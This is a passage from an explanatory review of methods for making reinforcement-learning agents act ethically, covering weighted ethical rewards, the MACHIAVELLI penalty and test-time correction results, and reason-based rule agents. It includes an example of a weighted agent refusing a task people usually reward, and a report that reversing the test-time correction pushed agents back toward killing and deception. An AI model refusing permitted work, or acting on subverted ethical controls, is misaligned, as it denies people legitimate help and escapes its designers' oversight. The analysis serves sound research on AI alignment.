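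The error is measured as the growth lost by an imagined population of copies of the agent, in which only copies that take the rewarded action are copied again. The population grows fastest when the share of copies that complete the task equals how often people reward completing it. The best fixed weights lose 0.074 units of growth per generation. A policy that learns a separate frequency for each situation loses only 0.005 after 20,000 generations. Its advantage depends on experience, because it acts on its initial assumption in a situation it has never met. It also learns what people reward, which may differ from what is right.

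An agent that always takes the higher-scoring action has the same difficulty. It completes the task when the task stakes T exceed w·C, the weight times the conduct stakes. With a weight of 1, it makes the choice people reward most often when C is below 2, but it needs a weight above 1.5 to obey the absolute rule when T = 3 and C = 2. At a weight of 1.6, it refuses a task with T = 1.75 and C = 1.25, although people reward completing that task 73% of the time.

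This is a fault in the ethical term, and a weighted sum can still solve the problem. If the designers double the penalty whenever C is 2 or more, a weight of 1 gives the right choice in both kinds of situation. They can do this only if they know where the absolute rules begin, which is a judgment they can't make by calculating the weight.

### Penalties in training and corrections afterwards

Designers can also leave the trained agent as it is and correct its choices while it acts. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares the two approaches on ten games from MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text-based adventures with labels for harmful actions such as killing and deception.

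The training-time method, from earlier work, uses a language model to flag harmful actions and subtracts a penalty from the agent's estimate of each flagged action's value. This resembles a weighted ethical reward, but the penalty applies to the estimated value, not the reward. The test-time method trains a classifier for each kind of harm, then mixes the classifier's preferred actions with those of an agent trained only on game points. A number α, from 0 to 1, sets the classifier's share.

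The table gives points as a percentage of those available, and violations relative to a random agent's, which are set to 100. The agent in the last row uses the true labels to choose its actions.

| Agent | Points | All violations | Killing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 11.98 | 100 | 100 |
| Game points only | 29.67 | 162.05 | 162.21 |
| Penalty during training | 27.65 | 105.70 | 102.31 |
| Test-time correction, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100.1 | 100.97 |
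| Test-time correction, α = 1 | 11.9 | 94.7 | 50.41 |
| True labels | 13.1 | 82.3 | 30.39 |

The training-time penalty offers a much better trade-off between points and total violations than the test-time method, although Mujtaba and colleagues conclude that the test-time method produces more ethical behaviour. The penalty kept 93% of the points earned by the agent trained on points alone and removed most of the extra violations. Switching from the penalty to the test-time method with α = 0.5 reduced violations by only about 5% and points by 44%. At α = 1, the agent earned about as many points as one acting at random.

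The totals understate what the test-time method can do, because they average over agents that were each corrected to avoid only one kind of harm. With α = 1, the method halved killings relative to random play, while the training-time penalty left them at about the random level. Designers who care most about one serious harm may therefore prefer the test-time method, if they can accept the loss of points.

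Both methods depend on classifiers that recognise harm, which is difficult when the harm is rare. The new classifiers had an average accuracy of 88.8% and found 89.6% of harmful actions. For killing, there were about 100 harmful examples and nearly 20,000 harmless ones. If the average rates held for killing, the classifier would flag about 90 harmful actions and more than 2,000 harmless ones. A larger α or a heavier penalty would make the agent avoid those harmless actions too.

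The test-time method lets designers change the ethical judgments without retraining the agent. But anyone who controls the correction can also reverse it. When Mujtaba and colleagues used it to encourage harm in agents trained with the penalty, killing and deception rose nearly to the levels seen in agents trained on points alone.

### Numbers and moral reasons

All these checks assume that numbers can represent ethical judgments. In the master's thesis *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, Lisa Dargasz argues that using ethical rewards already commits designers to consequentialism, the view that only consequences make actions right or wrong. Philosophers disagree about whether every moral theory can be put in consequentialist form. Dargasz also objects that numerical rewards resolve moral conflicts without anyone deciding how.

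In her example, a robot must cross a narrow bridge to rescue a drowning person, but someone is standing in the way and the robot might push them into the water. Suppose pushing someone in carries a penalty of 10 points and each rescue adds a reward of 6. The robot waits if one person is drowning but goes ahead if two are, because the reward of 12 exceeds the penalty of 10. If the chance of pushing the bystander in is only one half, it goes ahead even for a single rescue. The designers may never have considered these cases.

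Dargasz proposes an agent that reasons from explicit rules, such as "if someone is drowning, rescue them", and follows the higher-priority rule when rules conflict. When the agent acts wrongly, a human judge can tell it which reason it overlooked or ranked too low. The proposal builds on *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024), in which a theory of moral reasons determines which actions are permissible and a filter, called a shield, restricts the agent to them.

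Neufeld's *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* suggests that a reward doesn't have to measure consequences. A theorem prover determines whether an action is a violation, using explicit norms with priorities and exceptions, and the penalty only makes the agent act on that result. Every violation carries the same penalty, and the size of the penalty doesn't affect which policies are ethical, so the number adds no moral judgment when a policy without violations exists. Designers can also rank several norms explicitly and calculate weights from the ranking.

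The reply is weaker when every policy violates some norm. The agent then minimises a discounted total, so it breaks one promise now if doing so saves it from breaking two soon afterwards. Some moral theories forbid this trade-off. Separate penalties can change how much each violation counts against the others, but they can't represent the view that preventing future violations never justifies committing one now.

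A reason-based agent with a fixed priority for rescue over the bystander's safety acts the same way whether the risk of pushing the bystander in is 1% or 99%. Dargasz acknowledges that her framework neglects probabilities and suggests using expected outcomes to set priorities, which would bring back some of the calculation she objects to. Her agent also needs a reward to learn how to carry out a rescue, so designers still have to check that the reward matches the obligation.

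It is also hard to tell from behaviour whether an agent acts for the right reasons. Mao, Reinecke and colleagues (2023), in *Doing the right thing for the right reason*, propose increasing the task reward an agent gives up by helping and seeing whether it still helps. Agents trained with a reward that included others' interests were less sensitive to this increase than more self-interested agents. But an agent trained on a weighted sum helps until the task reward it gives up exceeds the weight times the benefit, so an agent with a large enough weight would pass the test at every level the experimenters tried. With explicit rules, by contrast, a judge can read the rules and correct a bad one, whether the agent obeys them through a shield or a penalty.
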